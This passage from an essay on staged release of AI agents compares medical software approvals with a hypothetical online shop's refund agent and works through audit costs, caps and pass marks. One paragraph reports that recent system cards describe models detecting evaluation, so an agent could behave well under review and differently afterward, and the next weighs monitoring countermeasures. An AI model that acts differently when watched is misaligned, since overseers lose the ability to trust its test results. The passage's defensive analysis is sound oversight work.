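There may also be no accepted standard for judging an agent's work. Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with an agent that reports on the economic effects of generative AI. Three retina specialists can grade a photograph on an accepted scale, but three economists might disagree about whether the report is any good, so a pass mark would mean little. Anthropic notes that the habits of programmers in its data may not transfer to law, medicine or finance, because people can run code to see if it works, whereas checking an agent's work in those fields can take a lot of effort.

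It is also harder for a person to take over from the agent. A clerk can read a refund request in three minutes, but an engineer who inherits a half-finished change to a large program may need hours to understand it. Few fields have an equivalent of the prescriber of record, whose license is at stake.

New models are a practical problem. An outside firm locked IDx-DR before its trial, but a company that rents a model may have to replace it when the supplier does. The shop could run the new version in the background, with no power to make payments, and check 600 of its decisions, which takes about 30 hours. A general office agent that handles 40 kinds of task would need 1,200 hours of checking for each new model. Few companies would do that, so most would test a few risky tasks and keep human approval or tight limits on access for the rest.

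A deeper weakness of staged release is that it assumes the software will behave the same way after the reviewers step back. Recent system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about new models, describe models that show signs of detecting when they are being evaluated. Such an agent could behave well during the approval stage and differently afterward. The medical cases offer little guidance on this problem, since a program that grades photographs has no apparent way to tell a trial from an ordinary clinic.

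The shop can reduce this risk by choosing its sample of refunds to check only after the agent has paid them, so that nothing in the request reveals the choice. Its second stage also helps because it repeats the same test once approval is no longer required, and a clear drop in performance would be a warning. Neither measure would reliably catch an agent that misbehaved only in rare circumstances. The caps would still limit the loss, which is the best argument for keeping them outside the model even after a long good record.

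### Will better models outgrow narrow limits?

Narrow limits may not be worth much effort if models improve so quickly that a cap set this year is too strict by next year. Anthropic's data offer some support for this view. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by the company's own staff doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang".

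Some limits have loosened in medicine too. Insulin pumps went from stopping insulin to giving correction doses, and Utah let software prescribe for acne within a year of signing its first agreement on renewals. Sedasys and the MiniMed 670G also showed that keeping a limit too tight has drawbacks.

But improved software didn't automatically get wider permission. The updated IDx-DR that the FDA cleared in 2022 kept the same intended use. Implanted defibrillators needed longer delays before treatment, and doctors learned this from trials of different settings, not from a device better at recognizing rhythms.

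Some limits also exist because information is missing. Doctronic's model can't detect that a patient's kidneys are failing if no one has tested them, however capable it becomes. A better refund agent will read photos of damaged goods more accurately, but it still can't determine whether a neighbor took a parcel. Limits that exist because the software makes mistakes should loosen as it makes fewer, but those due to missing information or irreversible harm need a different fix, such as a blood test or a signature on delivery.

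The shop can plan for this by deciding at the start how it would raise the cap. The evidence is easier to gather than it was for Sedasys, because staff already handle every refund above $100. The shop can run the agent in the background on requests for $100 to $250 and compare its answers with theirs, with no money at risk.

The pass mark would have to be stricter, though. A check costs $1.25 whatever the size of the refund, so if these refunds average $160, human approval is cheaper once about 0.8% of them are wrong. To leave a margin, the shop might set the pass mark at 0.5%. It would then need 600 refunds without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the agent meets it. An agent that gets 0.5% wrong, which is good enough for the $100 cap, would get through 600 refunds without a mistake only about 5% of the time.
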